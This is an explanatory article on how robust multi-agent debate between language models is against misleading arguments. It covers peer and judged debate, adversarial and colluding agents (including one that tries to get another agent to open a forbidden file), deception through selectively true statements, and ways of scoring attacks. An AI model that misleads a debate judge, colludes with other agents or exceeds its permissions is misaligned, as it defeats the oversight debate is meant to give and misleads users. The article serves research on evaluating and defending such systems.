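# How well multi-agent debate between language models withstands misleading arguments

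## What is multi-agent debate, and what counts as a misleading argument?

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) argue about a question before a final answer is chosen. Each participant, or agent, is one running copy of a model, and all the agents may be copies of the same model. Researchers use the name for two different procedures. In peer debate, which aims to produce better answers, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and then a vote or a coordinating model gives the final answer. In judged debate, two agents argue for opposing answers and a separate judge, human or model, picks one. This procedure is meant to help with supervision by letting a judge who knows less than the debaters work out which of them is right.

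Both procedures are a bet that exchanging arguments favours the truth. Sometimes the exchange favours a plausible mistake instead, or whichever agent argues best.

### Peer debate

The standard form of peer debate comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers the question alone. The program running the debate then shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning and prompts it for an updated answer. This step can repeat for as many rounds as the experimenter's budget allows.

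One example is a multiple-choice question about a cube. Each face has a positive integer on it, and each corner is labeled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1001. The options for the sum of the face numbers are (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 and (D) 31.

In the first round the three agents answer A, C and D. In the second round, having read one another's work, all three answer D, and D wins the vote. D is also correct. (The corner total equals the three sums of opposite faces multiplied together. The only way to write 1001 as a product of three whole numbers above 1 is 7 × 11 × 13, so the faces add up to 31.)

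Two agents made a beneficial switch here, from a wrong answer to the correct one. The procedure doesn't guarantee that agents will switch in that direction. The agent that started with the correct answer, D, was reading two wrong answers at the same time, and moving to C would have been a harmful switch. The same distinction applies to the group: a correction turns a wrong majority into a correct one, and a collapse turns a correct majority into a wrong one. The cube debate began in a three-way tie, so its label depends on how ties are broken. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) breaks them alphabetically, so the group started at A, a wrong answer, and the debate counts as a correction.

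Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the revision step as a formula. Leaving out the wording of the prompt, it is

$$g_i^{t} \sim l_i\left(q, \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i}, g_i^{t-1}\right)$$

where $l_i$ is the model behind agent $i$ and $g_i^{t}$ is that agent's response in round $t$. The model draws a new response given the question $q$, the other agents' previous responses and its own. None of these inputs marks which responses are correct, or which agents wrote theirs in good faith. The agent has to work that out from the text.

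Many experiments choose the final answer by majority vote. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for peer debate, divides the process into proposing, debating and deciding, and gives the decision to a coordinating model that reads the final responses. Unlike a vote, which only counts answer letters, this model also considers the arguments, so it can side with a well-argued minority but can also be persuaded by a bad argument.

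In early experiments, Du and colleagues mostly had three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, debate for two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, accuracy was 67.0% for a single agent, 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion, and 81.8% for debate. Sometimes the group reached the right answer even though every agent had started out wrong. But some debates settled on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

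### Judged debate

Judged debate is the older idea. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* because people can train an AI system by judging what it does, but some tasks are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose flaws in what the other says.

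Counting primes shows how debate could help a weak judge. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims to know how many primes there are below a number so large that no judge could count them. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, can point to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice's total was right, Bob has no wrong figure to point to and loses.

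Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge with limited computing time who checks a single agent's answers can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. They say clearly that this is only an analogy. Whether debate works with human judges and real models depends on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

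"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate in a small experiment. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal single pixels to a judge program that could not otherwise see the image. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar chose the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images.

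*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned early on whether debate's central claim holds when statements are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The original theory also assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) fixed this theoretical problem with protocols in which the honest side can always succeed using a polynomial (far smaller) number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, the result doesn't show that a human judge will recognise a good rebuttal.

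The two formats also run at different times, which affects how much harm a misleading argument can do. Peer debate runs whenever a user wants an answer, so a bad argument that succeeds makes one answer wrong. Irving and colleagues intended judged debate mainly for training, after which the system can give its answer without a debate. A judge who believes a bad argument during training rewards the agent that made it, and the agent may learn to make more like it.

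Some systems combine features of judged debate and peer debate. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) use two debaters, one of them instructed to disagree, and a judge model. The judge ends the debate once it sees a correct solution, or extracts an answer at the end if it hasn't seen one. The setup resembles judged debate, but it has the same purpose as peer debate, in this case to stop a model from keeping its first answer when it reviews its own work. One of their puzzles asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. A model checking its own work kept the intuitive but wrong answer of three, while the debate reached the correct answer of four. On 200 counter-intuitive problems, accuracy rose from 26% for GPT-3.5 alone to 37% with debate.

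### Where misleading arguments come from

A misleading argument is one that favours a wrong answer. Motive doesn't enter into the definition, so it covers some very different situations.

The most common kind of misleading argument is an honest mistake. Du and colleagues print a debate about a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent miscounts the rubies and gets 225 gems, while the other correctly gets 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrects its ruby count but still gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. It reaches 595 after one more exchange, but for two rounds it gave its partner bad arithmetic in confident prose. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often abandon correct answers after reading reasoning like this.

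An argument can also mislead without making a false claim, through strategic framing, which means choosing emphasis, order or style to favour one side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built judged debates from detective stories with known culprits. One debater accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Both have the same evidence and are told not to invent any. Each opens with the facts that suit its side, so the judge gets two accurate but slanted accounts. The experimenters then varied the style of one side's later speeches, such as by adding jargon or length. They did this equally often for the true and false accusations, but framing counts as misleading only when it supports the wrong answer.

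An adversarial agent has instructions to argue for a wrong answer whatever the others say. Unlike a mistaken agent, which may accept a better solution and then vote for it, an adversarial agent never changes its position. In *MADBench*, Liu and colleagues also placed several adversarial agents in one debate, either with a shared wrong answer or each with its own. Experimenters assign agents to lie partly because this makes the test repeatable, and it doesn't necessarily mean that real systems will choose to lie. The original proposal for judged debate doesn't require either agent to lie, since both may argue for the same answer. Irving and colleagues made one player a liar in their experiment to test whether honesty wins.

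These sources overlap. The liar in the digit experiment was an adversarial agent, yet every pixel it revealed was real, and it deceived only by choosing which ones to show. So it helps to consider an agent's intent separately from whether its statements are false. Fact-checking might catch an arithmetic slip, but it would not stop an agent that misleads using only true statements.

### What robustness means

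Defining a robust debate only as one where misleading arguments change no one's answer would make an agent that never changes its mind perfectly robust. A group of such agents would always return the vote it started with, so the debate would waste computing time.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) argues for a more useful, two-sided definition of robustness. A robust agent keeps its correct answers when it meets bad arguments and gives up its wrong answers when it meets good ones. In half of the test examples, the conversation contains a correct answer and the next message pushes a wrong one. In the other half, the wrong answer comes first and the next message offers the correct one. An agent that never changes its answer scores 50%, and so does an agent that always switches to the new one.

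They also trained models only to resist. Mistral-7B, a small open model, went from holding on to 25.3% of correct answers to holding on to 64.7%, but its acceptance of good corrections fell from 65.6% to 22.4%. Its overall score dropped slightly. The larger Llama-3.1-70B did much worse. After the same kind of training it accepted only 13.7% of the corrections it should have accepted, down from 61.5%, and it didn't even get better at keeping correct answers. (Part of the reason may be that some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all.)

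The same trade-off appears for whole groups with no adversary present. Li and colleagues analyzed 6,925 debates, each among three copies of one model, and calculated the effect of keeping every group's initial majority answer. This would have prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections, so overall accuracy would have been roughly eight percentage points lower.

Some reluctance to switch answers seems to help. Du and colleagues found that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Reluctance becomes a problem when it no longer depends on how good the opposing argument is.

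Robustness in this sense concerns the answers agents give. As Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out, an answer alone doesn't show whether a model has changed an internal belief or is merely going along with the other speaker.

### The question sets

To call an argument misleading, an experimenter needs to know the right answer, which is why most experiments use ready-made exam questions. Six sets recur:

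- MMLU is the set from which the cube question comes. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines and up to ten options each, from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*.
- GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to defeat a web search; *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it along with its hardest subset, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.
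- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, and Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, also provide a multiple-choice version.
- CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge with 12,247 multiple-choice questions, which Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, had crowd-workers write.
- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*; the agent has to produce a number, with no options to choose from.

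## How is robustness scored?

The question sets come with answer keys, so a researcher can mark each agent's answer, and the group's, at any point in a debate. But two researchers could report very different scores for the same debates, depending on whether they count groups or individual agents, what they compare the final answers with, and which questions they leave out.

### Group accuracy before and after debate

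The simplest score is the change in group accuracy. Let $A_0$ be the share of all questions on which the majority of the agents' first, independent answers is correct, and $A_T$ the same share after $T$ rounds of debate. Then

$$\Delta A = A_T - A_0$$

The effect of debate should be measured against the group's first vote, not the accuracy of one agent. Wynn and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the maths problems of GSM8K. One copy alone got 76.4% right, three copies voting without discussion got 87.6%, and the three got 84.2% after two rounds of debate. Voting raised accuracy by 11.2 points, and debate then lowered it by 3.4. Comparing the final score only with the single agent's would hide that loss and make debate appear to add 7.8 points.

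Even with the right starting point, a change in accuracy only gives the difference between gains and losses. Li and colleagues therefore sort debates into four cells, according to whether the group's majority was correct before debate and whether it was correct afterwards. Two of the cells are collapse and correction. The other two are "preserved" (correct both times) and "unrepaired" (wrong both times). Here are their results for three copies of GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, after three rounds of debate on 200 MMLU-Pro questions:

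| | Correct after debate | Wrong after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before debate** | 146 (preserved) | 6 (collapse) | 152 |
| **Wrong before debate** | 5 (correction) | 43 (unrepaired) | 48 |
| **Total** | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy went from 152 out of 200 (76.0%) to 151 out of 200 (75.5%), while the group went from wrong to right on 5 questions (corrections) and from right to wrong on 6 (collapses). The change in accuracy is corrections minus collapses, divided by the number of questions, which gives (5 − 6) / 200, a drop of half a percentage point. Because corrections and collapses nearly cancel out here, the two percentages alone can make the debate seem to have done almost nothing, even though 11 outcomes changed.

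To compare how well groups hold on to correct answers, each count needs its own denominator:

$$\text{collapse rate} = \frac{\text{collapses}}{\text{majorities correct before debate}} = \frac{6}{152} = 3.9\%$$

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{corrections}}{\text{majorities wrong before debate}} = \frac{5}{48} = 10.4\%$$

So a wrong majority was more than twice as likely to improve as a correct one was to collapse, and accuracy still fell. This is because the group had about three times as many correct majorities to lose as wrong ones to fix. In general, debate raises accuracy only if

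$$\frac{\text{correction rate}}{\text{collapse rate}} > \frac{A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

For GLM-4.6, the left side is about 2.6 and the right side is about 3.2. For a group that starts at 90% accuracy, the right side is 9. A model with the same two rates could therefore gain from debate on hard questions and lose from it on easy ones.

Using all questions as the denominator can make different models look alike. Li and colleagues found collapses on 1.61% of all questions for GPT-4o-mini and 1.50% for Qwen3-8B. As a share of correct majorities, the figures are 2.35% and 5.36%, because Qwen3-8B started with a correct majority on only 28% of its questions. (That 5.36% is three collapses out of 56, so the gap could still be luck.)

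Small changes in score can also depend on how questions with no clear majority answer at the start are counted. One panel of three different models scored 71.5% before and after debate, with 7 collapses and 7 corrections. But 28 of its 200 debates began with a tie for first place, which Li and colleagues broke alphabetically. When they counted ties as wrong instead, the same debates showed a net gain of 7 questions. Another run, on GPQA, had 21 corrections and 20 collapses. Four of those questions had no valid majority at the start, and leaving them out turned a net gain of one question into a net loss of one.

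### Switches by individual agents

Agents can change their answers without changing the majority, so many researchers also count switches by individual agents. The rates have the same form as those for groups:

$$\text{harmful switch rate} = \frac{\text{answers that go from correct to wrong}}{\text{answers that start correct}}$$

$$\text{beneficial switch rate} = \frac{\text{answers that go from wrong to correct}}{\text{answers that start wrong}}$$

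Some papers instead report switches as a share of all answers, which can give a very different impression. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which proposes a more efficient form of debate, reports that in a standard debate on MMLU, 14.85% of all responses went from correct to wrong and 6.11% went from wrong to correct. Another 66.81% stayed correct, so 81.66% started correct and 18.34% started wrong. Dividing the switches by these starting shares gives a harmful switch rate of 18.2% and a beneficial switch rate of 33.3%.

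Both versions are accurate. The shares explain the fall in accuracy from 81.7% to 72.9%. The rates are better for judging how agents respond to one another, since they don't depend on how many agents started out right. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) makes this argument and compares the two rates directly. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, it found that standard debate was more likely to make a correct agent wrong than to correct a wrong one. In the MMLU figures above, debate was more likely to correct a wrong agent than to make a correct one wrong, even though accuracy fell.

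A count of changed answers is much less useful if it doesn't separate changes for the better from changes for the worse. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate during debate (0.705 and 0.726). Yet 8.46% of correct majorities collapsed with Llama and 2.15% with Sonnet, although the Sonnet figure comes from only two collapses out of 93. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a panel's labels with those from a single reference model. Where the two differed, the panel's label was correct 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third, so most of the changes on the third dataset were for the worse.

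The score also depends on how far apart the two compared answers are. Wynn and colleagues pool switches from every round. An agent that goes from correct to wrong and back adds one harmful and one beneficial switch to their totals, but a comparison of its first and last answers would show no switch. Counting by round gives more detail about the discussion, while comparing the first and last answers is closer to what a user cares about.

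Some rates are narrower and cover only agents that give in to a majority. The "harmful conformity rate" in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) is the fraction of correct minority answers that change to the wrong majority answer in the next round. This is a reasonable way to study conformity, but it could miss the start of a successful attack. Suppose two honest agents are right and one adversarial agent argues against them. If one honest agent gives way, the switch doesn't count, because that agent was in the majority. The other honest agent is now a correct minority and can be counted, but the majority answer is already wrong.

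### Losing accuracy without persuading anyone

An adversarial agent usually gets a vote, and this can lower the group's accuracy before anyone has read its arguments. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, work out the size of the effect. Take a question with two options and three independent agents, each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

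$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Now replace one of the three with an agent fixed on the wrong answer. The group is right only if both remaining agents are right:

$$0.8^2 = 0.64$$

Accuracy drops 25.6 points, from 89.6% to 64%, even though no agent was persuaded. The drop occurs because a vote that is always wrong replaced one that was usually right. This effect could be called vote displacement.

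The size of the loss depends on which agent leaves and how many remain. If the three agents are right 75%, 80% and 85% of the time and the adversarial agent replaces the best of them, accuracy falls from 89.75% to 60%. In a group of five agents who are each right 80% of the time, replacing one takes accuracy from 94.2% to 81.9%. Replacing three of the five takes it to zero, because the two honest agents can never win a vote. (With more than two options the sums are messier, because agents with wrong answers may not agree on the same one.)

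Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates among three copies of a model, one of them adversarial. With GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, the two honest copies averaged 66.6% accuracy on their first answers, but the group's vote at that stage was right only 57.4% of the time. The copies hadn't yet seen one another's answers, so persuasion can't explain the gap.

One way to remove vote displacement is to compare the vote's accuracy at the start and end of the same debate. If the adversarial agent votes for the wrong answer both times, its vote lowers both figures, and the change between them comes from the other agents.

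A second way is to measure agreement with the adversarial agent, meaning the average share of the other agents that give the same answer as it does. For $N$ questions and $M$ agents, where $x_{q,j}$ is agent $j$'s answer to question $q$ and $a$ is the adversarial agent, it is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N(M-1)} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \sum_{j \neq a} \mathbb{1}\left[x_{q,j} = x_{q,a}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If agreement rises and accuracy falls between the first and last rounds, the other agents have probably moved towards the adversarial agent's answer.

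A third way is to count harmful switches among the honest agents only, which leaves the adversarial agent's vote out altogether.

For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the accuracy of the vote fell from 55.6% to 26.0% between the first and last rounds, and the honest agents' average accuracy fell from 61.6% to 33.5%. Agreement with the adversarial agent rose from 32.5% to 60.0%. Together, these changes are hard to explain unless the adversarial agent persuaded the honest ones.

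GPT-4o on the same question set is a more awkward case:

| GPT-4o on MMLU, one adversarial agent of three | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote correct | 81% | 75% |
| Honest agents correct, on average | 85% | 83.5% |
| Adversarial agent correct | 33% | 16% |
| Agreement with the adversarial agent | 33.5% | 23.5% |

The vote got 6 points worse while the honest agents barely changed, probably because the adversarial agent didn't always follow its instructions. It gave the correct answer a third of the time in the first round and about half as often in the last. Its vote therefore did more damage in the last round, so comparing the two rounds no longer cancels vote displacement.

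This also makes the agreement figure harder to interpret. Some of the early agreement was probably on the correct answer, so when the adversarial agent returned to its assigned wrong answer, agreement would have fallen even if the honest agents had kept their answers. The honest agents' own accuracy is the best guide here, although an average can hide harmful and beneficial switches that cancel out.

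Agreement also misses cases where an agent abandons a correct answer without adopting the adversarial agent's. In one debate from *MADBench*, Liu and colleagues asked which film ranked first in an all-time box-office table. Two honest agents correctly said *Avatar*, while three adversarial agents said *Avengers: Endgame*. After the debate, the honest agents said the evidence was unclear. Neither had switched to *Endgame*, so their agreement with the adversarial agents was still zero. But with no agent firmly defending *Avatar* anymore, the coordinating model chose *Endgame*, citing the consensus among the other three.

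Judged debate doesn't have this voting problem, because the debaters don't vote. Researchers usually score it by the judge's accuracy, though some also weight wrong verdicts by the judge's confidence.

### Attack success rate

Instead of comparing the start and end of one debate, an experimenter can run the same question twice, once with an attack and once without. In *MADBench*, Liu and colleagues keep the model, the random seed and the number of rounds the same in both runs. They define the attack success rate as

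$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{questions right without the attack and wrong with it}}{\text{questions right without the attack}}$$

They leave out questions that the system already gets wrong without an attack, since the attack can't have caused those errors. (They also divide this rate by the rate for a single agent under the same attack. The result, the amplification factor, indicates whether debate makes an attack more or less effective.)

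This score includes vote displacement. In the two-option example, suppose each of the two honest agents gives the same answer in both runs. The attack succeeds whenever exactly one of them is right and the replaced agent would have been right too. That happens on 25.6% of questions. Success is measured only on questions the original group got right, so the attack could have a success rate of about 29% even if the adversary persuaded no one. If three of five agents were adversarial and a majority vote decided, the success rate would be 100%.

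In *MADBench*, a coordinating model decides the outcome of each debate, so a majority of adversarial agents doesn't win automatically. When three of five GPT-4o agents colluded, the attack success rate was 28.30%, but only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the correct answer ended with a wrong one. The attack seems to have worked mostly by misleading the coordinating model rather than by convincing the honest agents. A reader who saw only the attack success rate would probably assume that the honest agents had been convinced.

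Random variation can also look like a successful attack, because language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose the three honest agents in the two-option example simply answered everything again from scratch. They would be wrong as a group on 10.4% of questions, so an "attack" that did nothing at all would have a success rate of 10.4%. (This assumes that every question is equally hard. Real models are more consistent than that on easy questions, so the true figure would usually be lower.)

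Using the same random seed should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. Liu and colleagues also tested colluding agents that had a goal other than causing a wrong answer, such as getting another agent to open a file it had no permission to read. The system still lost between 1.89% and 3.77% of its correct answers, which, judging by the percentages, is one or two questions out of 53. I would be cautious about drawing any conclusion from an attack success rate of a few percent on a test this small.

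The attack success rate also ignores questions that the system gets wrong without the attack but right with it. If an attack makes answers more erratic, some wrong answers will become right by chance, and accuracy will fall less than the attack success rate suggests.

### Two comparisons that answer different questions

Robustness can be scored by comparing the start and end of an attacked debate, which measures what changed during the discussion, or by comparing the final answers with and without an attack, which measures the total harm the attack did. The two scores can differ greatly.

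To see how they fit together, take some invented figures. An honest group starts at 89.6% and debate improves it to 92%. With one adversarial agent, the group starts at 64% and debate lowers it to 60%. Within the attacked debate, accuracy fell by only 4 points. Compared with the honest group's final result, it is 32 points lower:

$$\underbrace{60 - 92}_{\text{total: } -32} = \underbrace{(64 - 89.6)}_{\text{before discussion: } -25.6} + \underbrace{(60 - 64) - (92 - 89.6)}_{\text{during discussion: } -6.4}$$

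Most of the damage comes from vote displacement. The other 6.4 points come from the discussion, in which the attacked group lost 4 points and missed out on the 2.4 points it would have gained from an honest debate. Comparing only the start and end of the attacked debate would leave out those 2.4 points.

Amayuelas and colleagues compare debates with and without an adversarial agent, and also compare the first and last rounds of a debate. The comparison with and without an adversary is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a debate system, because a wrong answer matters equally to them whether it came from persuasion or a bad vote. The comparison between rounds is more useful for studying persuasion, though some agents might have changed their answers anyway. Measuring how many requires a no-peer control, in which an agent answers again without seeing any other agent's answer.

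### Comparing scores from different studies

Two studies can both report an "attack success rate" but measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in research on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One paper it discusses reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. But the new method drew 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising one, while the rival drew only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

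Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it validly. For debates, the first condition means checking how many agents were adversarial, whether a vote or a coordinating model made the decision, and whether the denominator was all questions or only those the system could answer without an attack.

That last choice matters even within one study. Judging from the percentages in *MADBench*, the GPT-4o system was right without an attack on 53 of 100 questions, and a system using the newer GPT-6 Astra was right on 61. Their attack success rates, 28.30% (15 of 53) and 3.28% (2 of 61), are therefore based on partly different questions. The gap is much too large for the difference in questions to explain all of it, but that difference could matter when two rates are closer.

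The second condition is easier to meet with multiple-choice questions, because a program only has to find a letter in the response and check it against the key. The result still depends on how the program picks the letter. When Li and colleagues removed a fallback rule that took the last valid letter in a response as the answer, 55 of 957 debates moved to a different cell of the four-cell table.

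The grader can cause larger errors when answers are free text. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against each of two systems 50% of the time, and an automatic grader is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

### What each score can establish

The strongest evidence of persuasion would be that honest agents switch to the adversarial agent's wrong answer more often than they choose that answer in matching debates without the adversarial agent. Each common score provides only part of this evidence.

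| Score | Denominator | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in group accuracy, start to end | All questions | Whether the group's answers got better or worse overall during debate | How many collapses and corrections there were, or what caused them |
| Change in group accuracy, with and without an attack | All questions | The total cost of the attack | How much of the cost came from persuasion and how much from votes |
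| Collapse and correction rates | Majorities that start correct, or that start wrong | How often a group loses a correct answer or fixes a wrong one | Which agents changed their answers, or why |
| Harmful and beneficial switch rates | Individual answers that start correct, or that start wrong | How often agents change their answers in each direction | Whether the group's answer changed, or whether another agent's argument was the cause |
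| Agreement with the adversarial agent | All answers by the other agents | Whether their answers moved closer to the adversarial agent's | Whether the movement was harmful, if the adversarial agent is sometimes right |
| Attack success rate | Questions right without the attack | How often a correct answer became wrong when the attack was present | Whether the attack persuaded any agent, or how many of the errors were random variation |

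## Do agents mislead one another when none is trying to?

Agents do mislead one another without trying to, often enough that in many experiments debate does no better than a simple vote. But honest agents also correct one another, and which effect is larger depends on the models and the task.

### Strong and weak agents together

Wynn and colleagues ran debates among three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in all ten possible combinations. These models differ a lot in ability. Answering alone on MMLU, they scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% respectively. Each group voted, debated for two rounds and voted again, on 100 questions per task with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of correct votes before and after debate:

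| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
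| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. Many of the changes are small compared with the standard errors, which range from about 1 to 4 points, so a fall of 0.8 points is weak evidence of a real decline by itself.

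The largest fall was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistrals dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%, below the score of a single Mistral working alone. The Mistrals, the weaker agents, already had a majority of the votes before the debate, so the 12-point loss came from answers that changed during it. A group of two Llamas and one Mistral, in which the stronger agents had the majority, also lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every task.

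The strongest evidence for debate in this table comes from the group with one GPT and two Llamas, which gained 4.4 points on GSM8K and 3.0 on MMLU. The group with one of each model gained more on MMLU (5.6 points), but it started 8 points below the group with one GPT and two Mistrals, which is odd because Llama is much better at MMLU than Mistral. Mixed groups often produce three different answers, so the starting score may depend heavily on which model's answer is used to break ties, and some of the gain may come from fewer ties after debate.

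More agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Correct-to-wrong switches also made up a larger share of answers in the second round than in the first, so an agent that resisted a bad argument once might still give in later. These switches were most common when no other agent shared the correct answer, and became rarer as more agents shared it. Some of them could be reasonable, since an agent that disagrees with all the others has often made a mistake.

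Wynn and colleagues also tried to give agents an incentive to be right, because people answer factual political questions with less partisan bias when they are paid for correct answers. They told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise the total. This didn't significantly reduce harmful switches, and in many cases there were more of them. The experiment tested only a prompt, and training a model with real rewards for accuracy might work better.

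### Why exchanging answers can leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why debate might not beat voting. In its model, each agent's belief is like a bag of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers a question by drawing a ball at random. If the bag holds 3 balls for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, the agent is right 60% of the time.

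In each round of debate, the agent reads everyone's latest answer, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. It then draws again from the fuller bag. (In the full model, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer from those. The chance of any one answer is the same.)

Let $S$ be the number of balls in the bag, $p$ the share that stand for the correct answer, and $n$ the number of answers the agent reads. If each of those answers is also correct with probability $p$, the agent expects to add $np$ correct balls to the $Sp$ it already has. Its expected new share is

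$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$$

So the agent's expected accuracy doesn't change. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler may win or lose any round, but breaks even on average.

Here is how this works for three agents that each start with 3 correct balls and 2 wrong ones:

| Correct answers in the round | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
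|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

Agents improve in almost two thirds of these debates, but when they get worse, they lose more than they typically gain when they improve. The weighted average stays at exactly 60%.

Voting does help. A majority of these three agents is right 64.8% of the time, even though each one is right only 60% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that if the correct answer is even slightly more likely than any other, a vote becomes almost certain to find it as the group grows. Their general bound applies only to larger groups, such as 45 or more agents when there are four options and the correct answer has a 30-point lead. In this model, the gain comes from having several agents, and talking adds nothing on average.

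Debate can even make the majority vote slightly less accurate. In the three-agent example, the majority is right 64.2% of the time after one round of debate, down from 64.8%. The agents have all added the same balls, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The experiments in *Debate or Vote* mostly agree with the theory. They used five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, with three ways of organising the debate and three different lengths:

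| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best of the nine debate settings | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst of the nine debate settings | 65.5% | 56.7% |

A set of 100 arithmetic problems accounts for most of Qwen's gap between voting and debate. On that set, the vote was right 99% of the time and the standard two-round debate 76%. Without it, Qwen's results are essentially tied, with the same debate averaging 73.4% and the vote 73.2%, while Llama's vote still leads by about 2.5 points.

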